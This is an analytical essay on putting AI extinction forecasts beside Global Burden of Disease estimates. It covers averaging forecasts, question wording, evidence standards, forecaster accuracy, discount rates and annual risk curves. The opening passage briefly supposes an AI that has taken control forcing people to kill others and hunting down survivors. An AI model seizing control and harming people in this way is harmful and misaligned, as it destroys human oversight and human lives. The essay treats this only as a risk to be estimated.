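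The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control would not need to kill everyone quickly. It could force some people to kill others and hunt down the survivors over any length of time. This is a good reply to the point about isolated communities, but it assumes that the AI has taken control, and the RAND team did not estimate how likely that is.

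For an expected-burden estimate, the RAND work is more useful for sorting outcomes by severity than for supplying a probability. It suggests that a nuclear war started by AI should be classed as a global catastrophe rather than an extinction event, but it gives no reason to think such a war is unlikely.

### Mean or median

Most published forecasts are medians. The median describes the middle of a group well, and a single extreme answer hardly affects it. An expected burden calls for a mean. Suppose that several forecasters disagree and the analyst cannot tell who is right. Write p for each forecaster's probability and w for the chance that this forecaster is the one to believe, with the w's adding up to 1. The analyst's own probability is then:

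P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If all the forecasters deserve equal trust, this is the ordinary average.

If nine forecasters give a probability of 0.1% and a tenth gives 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is (9 × 0.1% + 20%) / 10 = 2.09%. Using the mean instead of the median makes the expected burden 21 times as large, and the one outlier accounts for 96% of it.

The main reason to count the outlier is that the median does not reflect how high a minority's estimates are. It would still be 0.1% if four of the ten forecasters said 20%, although few people would board an aircraft that four out of ten engineers thought had a one-in-five chance of crashing. The outlier may also know something that the others have missed. The influenza estimate similarly depends on unusual cases. Rare, severe pandemics account for most of the expected deaths, so excluding them because they are unusual would leave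 out most of what the estimate is meant to measure.

There are also good reasons to be cautious about using the mean. An outlier may have misread the question, or may have written 20% to mean "worth taking seriously". If funders are known to use the mean, one person can multiply a budget by exaggerating. The other nine forecasters' estimates also barely affect the mean. If they had all said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, it would have fallen only from 2.09% to 2.00%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median improved accuracy on the 38 XPT questions with known answers, though all were short-range.

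Some analysts compromise with the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten forecasts multiplied together, which is about 0.17% in this example. It makes sense if the forecasters are all reading the same evidence with some random error. The arithmetic mean is better if one of them might be right and the others badly wrong. For the reference class of species that die out when a more intelligent one arrives, the arithmetic mean is 13 times the geometric mean.

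Keeping the arithmetic mean and arguing about the weights is more transparent. If an analyst gives the outlier only a 1% chance of being right and puts the other 99% on the remaining nine estimates, the result is 0.30%, still three times the median. The analyst would have to be almost certain that the outlier is wrong to justify using the median. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, using the mean instead of the median roughly triples the estimated risk. A careful analyst would report both and state how much of the mean comes from the highest answers.

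### How the wording changes the number

Forecasts can differ simply because they address different questions, and the most important difference is the outcome being forecast. Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of human resources that AGI would come to control are 16–26%, many times higher than the averages for extinction. The 5% median from AI researchers covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and people who had lost control of their future might still live out their lives. If half of that 5% were disempowerment without deaths, multiplying the whole figure by the world's population would give twice the correct number of expected deaths.

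"Extremely bad" outcomes are even vaguer. According to *An International Agreement*, 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI's effects would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction. Readers sometimes mistake the percentage of researchers for the probability of the outcome.

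The end date can matter just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The table compares their forecasts with some from the XPT, where a subset of participants answered further questions after the tournament.

| Question | Less worried group | More worried group |
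|---|---|---|
| XPT: extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| XPT: extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| XPT: extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Collaboration: existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Collaboration: a wider set of AI disasters within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The last two rows show that the sceptics and the worried group gave probabilities more than a hundredfold apart for this century, but nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The longer-term question covered a wider set of disasters, including cases in which AI halved the human population and greatly reduced wellbeing, so the definition explains part of the change. Still, much of the dispute seems to be about when AI would become dangerous. An analyst who uses the sceptics' figure for 2100 should not assume that they consider AI safe.

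In the XPT rows, the superforecasters' answer more than quadrupled when the question assumed that advanced AI arrives. Some of that increase may come from the wording, because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction. Superforecasters in the main tournament had already given 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100. The assumption also makes less difference to the forecasts of people who already expect advanced AI. Both groups in the collaboration put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, and for someone with that view, assuming its arrival can raise a forecast by no more than about a ninth.

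Forecasters also have to guess what people will do about the risk, and most questions do not specify what response to assume. Some XPT participants gave lower probabilities because they expected regulation and safety research to work. Some members of the 2026 panel thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a tenth of humanity died. The Harvard organisers instead added a note about "unimpeded" development to their question, which may be one reason the answers were so high.

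A forecast that already includes future precautions is suitable for ranking AI against other causes of death, because the figures for malaria and measles also reflect current efforts against them. It is less suitable for judging whether to fund those precautions. Suppose the risk is 8% without a new safety programme and 4% with it, and forecasters think there is a 75% chance that somebody will fund it. They will report a risk of 5%. A funder who starts from that 5% and assumes the programme would halve it will expect to remove 2.5 percentage points of risk, but the programme would actually remove 4.

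## Whether a forecast can stand beside an epidemiological estimate

A probability of catastrophe rests on judgement, however carefully an analyst chooses it. The figures for heart disease and malaria are based mostly on past deaths, and epidemiologists follow detailed rules for turning death records into estimates. A forecast could not satisfy most of these rules, so an analyst who puts both kinds of figure in one table has to justify doing so.

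### How a disease gets its figure

For the 2023 round of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), researchers used 55,761 sources to estimate deaths from 292 causes. The most useful sources are death certificates from countries that register nearly every death. Elsewhere, interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms, and a doctor or computer program infers the cause from their answers, a method called verbal autopsy. Surveys, censuses, cancer registries and police records fill some of the remaining gaps.

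Many death certificates name something too vague to count as an underlying cause, such as heart failure. The researchers call these entries garbage codes and reassign the deaths to more likely causes. They discard a source for any place and year in which it captures less than half of the deaths, or in which the worst garbage codes make up more than half. According to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, these rules removed 283 country-years of data, where a country-year is one country's records for one year.

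Statistical models then provide estimates for places and years without good records. For 214 of the causes, the researchers fit many candidate models to part of the data, test how well each predicts the part they held back, and combine the results. They then draw 250 values from the range of possible answers and use the middle 95% as the uncertainty interval.

The interval is much wider relative to the estimate for some causes than for others. Tuberculosis caused an estimated 1.01 million deaths in 2023, with an interval of 807,000 to 1.24 million. Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which requires a laboratory test to identify, caused an estimated 95,500 deaths, with an interval of 28,900 to 224,000.

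### Rating the evidence for a risk factor

A death certificate may show that someone died of lung cancer, but not whether smoking caused it. To estimate the burden from a risk factor, GBD researchers therefore rely on studies that compare people with different levels of exposure. The 2023 round covers 676 risk-outcome pairs. For 256 of them, they used a method called burden of proof, which also rates the evidence.

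Zheng, Afshin and colleagues (2022), in *The Burden of Proof studies*, explain how it works. They collect the studies of a pair, fit a curve showing how risk changes with exposure, leave out the most outlying 10% of observations, and correct for weaknesses in study design. They then measure how much the studies still disagree and widen the uncertainty to match. For a harmful exposure, the 5th percentile of this wider range gives a cautious curve, close to the smallest effect that the data allow. Averaging the cautious curve over the usual range of exposure gives an excess risk, which they convert to a score and then to stars:

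score = ln(1 + excess risk)

| Stars | Cautious estimate of excess risk | Pairs with this rating, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| One | none | 40 |
| Two | up to 15% | 72 |
| Three | 15% to 50% | 46 |
| Four | 50% to 85% | 14 |
| Five | over 85% | 8 |

The link between smoking and lung cancer gets five stars. On the central estimate, smoking a pack a day for 20 years makes lung cancer about five times as likely. On the cautious curve, smoking raises the risk by an average of 106.7%, for a score of ln 2.067, or 0.73. The link between red meat and heart disease barely gets two stars. Eating 100 grams a day raises the risk by 12% on the central estimate, but by an average of only 1% on the cautious curve.

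The GBD can include a risk-outcome pair even when the evidence for it is weak. *Health effects associated with exposure to intimate partner violence against women* explains that every pair is eligible except those with zero stars. The zero-star rating depends on a narrower interval that leaves out disagreement between studies. Zheng and colleagues advise policymakers to pay attention to one- and two-star risks because they are unlikely to all be harmless. A weakly supported risk that affects nearly everyone may also do more damage than a well-proven one that affects few people.

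### The case against a shared table

A forecast of AI catastrophe lacks the kind of evidence that supports an epidemiological estimate. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no deaths to count, no cases to hold back for testing a model, and no groups with different levels of exposure to compare.

The range around the forecast also differs in meaning from the interval for tuberculosis, which more death records would narrow. If ten times as many AI researchers had answered the 2023 survey, it would have measured their beliefs more precisely, but some would still have answered 0% and others 70%.

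An epidemiologist could argue that a shared table misleads people even if every row has an accurate footnote, because readers remember the rank and the number and assume that every row met the same standard of evidence. GBD researchers discard a death register that misses more than half of the deaths, so it would be odd to accept a row with no register. Better records can also show that a GBD figure was wrong, and the next round will correct it, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to correct a budget based on it.

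Forecasts can also be wrong by much more than epidemiological estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. An eightfold underestimate of the burden of ischaemic heart disease, the leading cause of DALYs, would rank it well below malaria. And if expert opinion is enough to justify a row in the table, any cause that worries a panel of experts could qualify for one, which could take priority away from diseases that are certainly killing people now.

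### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the GBD's own standard of evidence is less uniform than it appears from its tables. Its researchers publish an estimate for every country, year, age group and sex, even where they have no data on causes of death. Byass's *Reflections on the Global Burden of Disease 2010 Estimates* warned users of an earlier round that "estimates are estimates, and not measurements".

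The differences can matter for policy. *Reliable direct measurement of causes of death in low- and middle-income countries* contrasts GBD figures with those from a large Indian mortality study, which put deaths among women aged 30 to 69 at 33,000 from cervical cancer and 20,000 from breast cancer. The GBD estimated that breast cancer killed more Indian women than cervical cancer. Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, report that estimates of child mortality from the World Health Organization and from the institute that leads the GBD have differed by 15–20% in several regions. They add that wide uncertainty intervals are routinely dropped before the numbers reach policymakers.

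This reply reduces the difference between the two kinds of figure but does not eliminate it. A model for a country without death records can use death counts for the same disease from other countries, but no such counts exist for an AI catastrophe. A disagreement of 15–20% is also tiny compared with those among forecasters.

Leaving a risk out has the same effect on a budget as estimating its burden at zero, except that nobody has to defend the zero. If a foundation divides $100 million among causes in proportion to their estimated burden, and AI has no estimate, AI gets nothing.

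*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers raised the alarm without large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, and they cannot avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture, accepts that nobody can specify such probabilities as an actuary would, but argues that abandoning cost–benefit analysis would still mean giving up a disciplined way to weigh the loss.

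The argument about zero applies to funders choosing among all causes. It is weaker for a health ministry deciding how many hospital beds to build, because the ministry needs a table of existing disease. The argument also shows only that funders need some estimate of catastrophic risk, not that the available forecasts are good.

### How well forecasters have done

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

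On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
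| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters overestimated at least one technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

More recent forecasts of AI have had the same problem. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about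 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd's sample is also not systematic, because he was scoring his own forecasts, several of which were too slow, and chose which other predictions to include. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same pattern and calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". Top human forecasters and the AI programs that now match them on ordinary questions have both underestimated AI progress year after year. As recently as the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

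A few people have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. Forecasters have predicted AI's economic effects better than its abilities, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on both.

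### From progress to extinction

A forecast of extinction from AI combines two judgements:

P(extinction from AI) = P(dangerous AI is built) × P(extinction, if it is built)

The record on AI progress mostly concerns the first term, the chance that dangerous AI arrives. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 30% chance that it arrives this century and a 2% chance that it then causes extinction, for a total of 0.6%. If we raise the 30% to 90% because of the record, the total triples to 1.8%. The same correction changes the total much less for people who already expected such AI.

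Nobody has tested the second term. A person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep control of it. The two judgements may be connected, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and a habit of expecting little change could distort both. That is a reason to give the superforecasters' very low figures somewhat less weight, but it does not show that the experts' higher figures are correct.

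The tournament data are also inconclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Many of those questions were about energy or weapons, so accuracy on them may be weak evidence of anyone's judgement about AI.

More questions will resolve in 2030, but the ones about extinction will not help much in judging which group forecasts better. The experts gave a 99.98% probability that AI would not wipe out humanity by then, and the superforecasters gave 99.9999%. If both groups turn out to be right, the difference is too small to favour either. Questions about smaller AI accidents would be a better test, because some of those accidents will probably happen.

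### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

Very low estimates have a further problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

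Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. With the same two assumptions, a reported risk of one in a million would roughly double, and a reported risk of 1% would hardly change.

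An error rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

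Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from an American collider below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. It did turn out to be flawed, because it relied partly on the survival of planets and stars through natural collisions of the same kind, and observers could exist only where their own planet had survived. Two researchers noticed and corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and the corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

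A weakness of the method is that it relies on an assumed chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The thousandfold increase in the first example depends on setting that chance at one in a thousand. If it were also one in a billion, the increase would disappear. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this term is the hardest to estimate. A flawed safety argument does not by itself make a disaster likely, so the analyst needs another reason to think the danger is real.

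They also answer the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Because there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Having several independent arguments for safety also helps, because all of them would have to be wrong for a disaster to happen.

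For AI, the formula matters most when the estimate is very low. Suppose a sceptic calculates a risk of 0.01% by comparing AI with earlier technologies, but admits a 5% chance that the comparison is wrong and a 2% risk if it is. The sceptic's estimate should be about 0.11%, 11 times the original. Estimates near 100% have to come down for the same reason, though by a smaller factor. Someone who calculates a risk of 99.9%, but sees a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and a 5% risk if it is, should say about 90%.

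### Ways to report the two kinds of figure

The simplest solution is to print disease estimates and forecasts in separate tables. This preserves the standard of evidence for the disease table and prevents readers from mistaking a forecast for a count. However, funders may read only the disease table and so again treat the risks missing from it as zero. Using the same units in both tables and printing them on the same page would reduce that danger.

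Another option is a single table with a grade beside each row. The GBD's star ratings are a precedent, but they would need changing because they combine the strength of the evidence with the size of the effect, so a well-documented but small risk can never get five stars. A label naming the method would be clearer, such as "counted", "modelled from counts", "simulated" or "expert opinion". It should be in the table, where readers will see it. In *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, the star ratings appear only in an appendix.

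A range in place of a single number would show how uncertain the forecast is, provided that the table also explains what each range means:

| Cause | Deaths a year | Range | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.01 million | 807,000 to 1.24 million | 95% uncertainty interval |
| Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 95,500 | 28,900 to 224,000 | 95% uncertainty interval |
| Pandemic influenza | 720,000 | 430,000 to 1 million | 40% either way, chosen by judgement |

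The range for AI would run between the estimates of different forecasters. It would show how much they disagree about the average annual death toll, not how many people could die in a given year, which could be anything from zero to everyone alive. A range that wide would accurately show that the cause can't be given a single rank.

GBD researchers normally include disagreement between studies in their intervals for risk factors, but they make an exception for tobacco because of concerns about how policymakers would interpret the very wide intervals that would result.

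The last method is to shrink an uncertain estimate towards a prior, meaning a figure that seemed reasonable before anyone looked at the forecast. Write E for the estimate, M for the middle of the prior, and v for the variance of each on a logarithmic scale. The adjusted figure B is:

log B = w × log E + (1 − w) × log M, where w = v(M) / (v(M) + v(E))

The earlier example of a 1% extinction risk per century gave an estimate of 41 million DALYs a year. If the prior is centred on 1 million, and the estimate and the prior each have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, w is one half and the adjusted figure is 6.4 million. The estimate for ischaemic heart disease would hardly change, because its interval is narrow.

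Shrinkage keeps a speculative number from dominating a table just because it is large, but the result depends heavily on the prior, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about the prior. Forecasters who began with a base rate have already done some shrinking, so an analyst who shrinks their estimate again may push it too low. The 6.4 million is also a median. An expected burden requires the mean, which would be about 24 million because the remaining uncertainty includes some very high values. An analyst who shrinks an estimate should therefore publish the original figure and the prior beside the result, so that a funder who prefers a different prior can redo the calculation.

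## Choosing a discount rate and a time horizon

All the burden figures so far count a year of life lost in 2100 the same as one lost this year. Most governments would not do that in a cost–benefit analysis. They apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less. At a rate of r, an event t years from now gets the weight:

1 / (1 + r)^t

The choice of discount rate matters little for a disease that kills people every year, but it can change the expected burden of a catastrophe that may be decades away as much as the dispute between superforecasters and AI experts does.

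### Four reasons to discount

The British rate shows the reasons clearly because the Treasury adds it up from separate parts. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which supplements the government's *Green Book* on appraising projects, sets the rate for the first 30 years at 3.5%:

0.5% for impatience + 1.0% for catastrophic risk + (1.0 × 2.0%) for rising incomes = 3.5%

The last part, rising incomes, is the largest. The Treasury assumes that consumption per person will grow by 2% a year, and that an extra pound matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. A pound in 2060 will therefore do less good than a pound today. This reasoning does not apply to life-years, because a year of life is not worth less to a richer person. So the Treasury leaves out the 2% when discounting health effects and uses a rate of 1.5%.

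Impatience is more disputed. A death in 2080 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today, though many people would rather have good health now than later. The Treasury cites a plausible range of 0% to 1% for the impatience rate. For projects that run beyond 50 years, it tells analysts to repeat the calculation with the rate set to zero. This follows the Stern Review of climate economics, which called it ethically indefensible to apply impatience to large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present.

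The chance that society will not survive is a reason to discount future life-years. A vaccine that would save lives in 2080 will save none if society does not survive until then. It is difficult to choose the right size for this discount and to avoid applying it twice.

A fourth reason to discount health is consistency with costs. Suppose $1 million buys 100 life-years today. Invested at 3%, the money doubles in about 24 years and could then buy 200. An analyst who discounts money but not health will find the programme cheaper with every delay, and so will always conclude that it is best to wait. Discounting both at the same rate avoids this absurd conclusion. But a burden table contains no costs, so this is not a reason to discount the table itself. Waiting is also a poor plan if the catastrophe might happen before the money is spent.

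### Why the GBD stopped discounting

The GBD used to discount future years of healthy life by 3% a year, both in its first round, for 1990, and in the World Health Organization's later updates. It also weighted years by age, so a year of life at 25 counted for about one and a half times the average, and years in early childhood and after the mid-fifties counted for less than the average.

Mathers and Stevens (2013), in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, report that the two adjustments together reduced the burden of a newborn's death from 80 or more DALYs to about 33. Worldwide, the adjustments cut the years of life lost in 2011 from 1,567 million to 765 million.

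The best-known argument for discounting future health benefits is about research itself. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (2006), edited by Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and colleagues, explains that a research programme or the eradication of a disease can produce benefits that never end. Without discounting, those benefits would outweigh anything a health service could do for its present patients, and the whole budget would go to research and eradication. The argument uses discounting to prevent the present generation from sacrificing too much, and does not imply that future health is worth less.

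Preventing extinction also has benefits with no obvious end, so the same problem arises, but discounting is an indirect way to solve it. A funder could instead limit the share of the budget that goes to long-term work, or count benefits only up to a stated date. Outsiders could see and criticise either choice more easily than a discount rate inside a formula.

The GBD's researchers dropped both adjustments in the 2010 round, after meeting with 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists in July 2011. IHME, the institute that leads the study, says that both had caused extensive debate. According to Mathers and Stevens, the main reason for the change was that the DALY had been more clearly defined as a measure of lost health, rather than of the value that society places on that loss. Under that definition, a lost year of health counts the same whenever it occurs. The old method was also inconsistent,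 because it discounted disability from the year a person fell ill but discounted lost life from the year of death. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* adds that the researchers wanted DALYs to be simpler to calculate and interpret.

When the 2006 volume compared the two methods on data for 2001, causes that kill children, such as measles and malaria, gained some importance without discounting, but the ranking changed little. All the causes compared were already killing people, so the comparison does not show that discounting would matter as little for a cause whose deaths may lie 50 years ahead.

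### What official guidance requires

Discounting is still standard when an agency compares costs with benefits, although the rates differ widely.

| Body | General rate | Rate for health |
|---|---|---|
| UK Treasury | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| US federal agencies | 3% and 7% | the same |
| US Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine | 3% | 3% |
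| Canadian government | 7% | 3% |

NICE, which assesses medicines for the British health service, discounts health effects at more than twice the rate the Treasury advises. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury* records a request for the Chancellor to raise this difference with NICE. The Treasury replied only that NICE is independent and was reviewing its methods.

American discount rates have changed with the administration. Freeman and Groom (2026) write in the technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, prepared for the British Treasury, that the Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% rates with a single rate of 2% in 2023, and that the Trump administration restored the older guidance in 2025. The restored 3% rate comes from the average return on government bonds in the three decades before 2003.

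Discount rates often fall for the distant future because nobody knows what growth will be. The Treasury's health rate drops from 1.5% to 1.286% after 30 years and to 1.071% after 75. A life-year 74 years from now has a weight of 0.36 under this schedule, compared with 0.10 under the general schedule, which starts at 3.5%.

The separate health rate may not last. In their main report, Freeman and Groom recommend 3% for nearly all projects, including health. Analysts would first convert health into money, and the value of a year of health could rise by about 2% a year as people become richer. That would cancel most of the discounting, so the results would differ little from those under the present health rate. For pandemic preparedness and similar protection against disasters, they recommend 1.5%. With the same 2% growth in the value of health, a life-year saved in the future would count slightly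 more than one saved today. The review is independent, and the Treasury may accept or reject its recommendations.

### Where discounting enters the calculation

Discounting can reduce the burden of a future death in two ways. It gives less weight to the years the victim would have lived, because most of them fall decades after the death. It also reduces the whole loss according to how far in the future the death is. The table applies each step to a person who would have lived another 50 years.

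| Discount rate | DALYs from a death today | Weight on a death 74 years away | DALYs from that later death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 1% | 39 | 0.48 | 19 |
| 3% | 26 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 7% | 14 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

At 3%, a death in 2100 thus counts for about one-seventeenth of its undiscounted burden. At 7%, it almost disappears.

Discounting reduces the value of benefits less over shorter periods. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, value a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. The cut would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years, which reduces its value to $646 billion at a 7% discount rate; at 3% it would be about $945 billion. If the same benefit arrived in 74 years, it would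 be worth $8.5 billion at 7%.

An analyst who adds a catastrophe to the GBD's table should not discount only that row. In the earlier example, a 1% extinction risk per century came to 41 million DALYs a year. Discounting the lost years at 3% cuts this to 21 million, and also discounting for a 74-year delay before the deaths cuts it to 2.4 million. A reader comparing 2.4 million with the undiscounted 193 million for ischaemic heart disease would underestimate the catastrophe's relative burden by a factor of 17.

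Discounting every row would be consistent, but it would still favour some causes. At 3%, 50 years of life lost to an early death shrink by about half, while 30 years shrink by about a third. The burden of low back pain would not shrink at all, because the GBD now counts disability in the year when people live with it. Schroeder (2012), in *Incidence, prevalence, and hybrid approaches to calculating disability-adjusted life years*, shows that if nobody discounts, the choice of year in which to record a loss is only a matter of accounting. With discounting, that choice can change how large one condition's burden appears relative to another's.

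The simplest rule is to leave the burden table undiscounted and to discount later, when comparing a programme's benefits with its costs. A single-year table does not need the second kind of discounting anyway, because it should show the deaths expected in that year, not in the distant future.

### When the risk falls

The annual figure depends heavily on when the danger is expected. Take a 10% risk of human extinction and a constant population of 8.2 billion:

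| Period of the 10% risk | Annual risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.105% | 8.6 million |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 86 million |

The second figure is higher than the 60.0 million deaths from all causes in 2023. At 50 years per death, it comes to 4.3 billion DALYs a year, about one and a half times the world's whole disease burden. Yet both rows have the same total over the period, 820 million expected deaths. Discounting at 3% would reduce that total to about 270 million for the century and 710 million for the decade.

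A forecast of 10% "by 2100" is compatible with a risk that is spread evenly over the period, concentrated in the next ten years, or absent until 2090. An analyst who spreads the 10% evenly adds an assumption that the forecasters did not make. If the risk is in fact concentrated in the next ten years, the even spread makes the estimated burden far too low while there is still time to act and far too high afterwards.

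Shulman and Thornley openly assume that the risk is constant over time. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and combine them into a risk of at least 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They point out that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than ten years away, and that new technology could make nuclear war more likely later in the century. However, people will probably be better prepared by then.

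### Building a risk curve

Forecasts for several dates make it possible to replace the flat rate with a curve. Write P(a) for the cumulative risk by an earlier date a, and P(b) for the risk by a later date b. The annual risk between them is:

h = 1 − [(1 − P(b)) / (1 − P(a))]^(1/(b − a))

For example, in the rapid-progress scenario, the 2026 expert panel's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. For the years from 2030 to 2050, the formula gives 1 − (0.95 / 0.99)^(1/20), or 0.21% a year. The table shows the annual risk for each period. Its last column applies the formula to the average of the two scenarios' cumulative risks, which treats the scenarios as equally likely.

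| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 0.02% | 0.25% | 0.14% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% | 0.13% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| Flat rate to 2100 | 0.03% | 0.14% | 0.08% |

If the scenarios are equally likely, the risk in the next few years is about 60% higher than the flat rate. If such a catastrophe killed a quarter of humanity on average, the expected toll would be about 2.8 million deaths a year until 2030, compared with 1.7 million at the flat rate. After 2050 it would be 1.3 million a year. The annual risk is highest at the start if progress is rapid, and peaks between 2030 and 2050 if progress is slow.

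The curve jumps at 2030 and 2050 because the institute asked about those dates, and a smooth line through the same points would fit the data equally well. Using medians is also a problem because the median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people. An analyst who has the individual forecasts should average the cumulative risks across forecasters at each date and then apply the formula. A forecaster who gives a lower cumulative risk for a later date has made a mistake, because an event that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100.

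### How far ahead to count

Even with a good curve, the analyst has to choose a time horizon. A longer horizon never lowers the cumulative risk, but it can lower the annual average. In the last column above, the average is 0.14% a year up to 2030 and 0.08% a year up to 2100.

A time horizon of about five years, matching a budget cycle, has practical advantages. The funder can revise the estimate at the next budget, and only forecasts over such periods can be checked in time to learn from them. It is also the natural horizon for a row in an annual burden table. But it is a bad guide to research, because a programme that needs five years to produce results can reduce only the risk that remains after that, and a five-year horizon leaves out all of that risk.

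Another option is to count only losses to people alive now. This gives taxpayers a direct interest in the result and avoids the question of how to value people not yet born. It leaves out little of the loss from catastrophes in the near future. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025.

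By 2100, the 1.38 billion people who were under ten in 2020 will be in their eighties. Even if all of them were still alive and had ten more years to live, they would lose about 14 billion years of life if extinction happened then. In 2020, extinction would have taken about 440 billion years of life from the people then alive. On this view, the loss in 2100 is around 3% of the loss in 2020, before any discounting. An analyst who multiplies a risk in 2100 by 8.2 billion lives is counting mostly people who have not been born.

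A century is the usual horizon for published forecasts, and it covers dangers that may take decades to develop. If the two scenarios are equally likely, half of the panel's 6% risk by 2100 comes after 2050. The estimate for those later decades, however, rests on the least testable judgements and on a world that nobody can describe in any detail.

The lifetime of people now alive seems the best main time horizon for a research budget. It is long enough for research to produce benefits, and it does not depend on contested views about future generations. The annual table can still show the burden for the current budget period, with the burden over the century on a separate line.

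### Counting extinction twice

The Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk causes trouble when the project under study is meant to prevent a catastrophe. A risk curve already allows for the chance that humanity does not survive. With a constant annual extinction risk h, the expected deaths in year t are:

N × h × (1 − h)^(t − 1)

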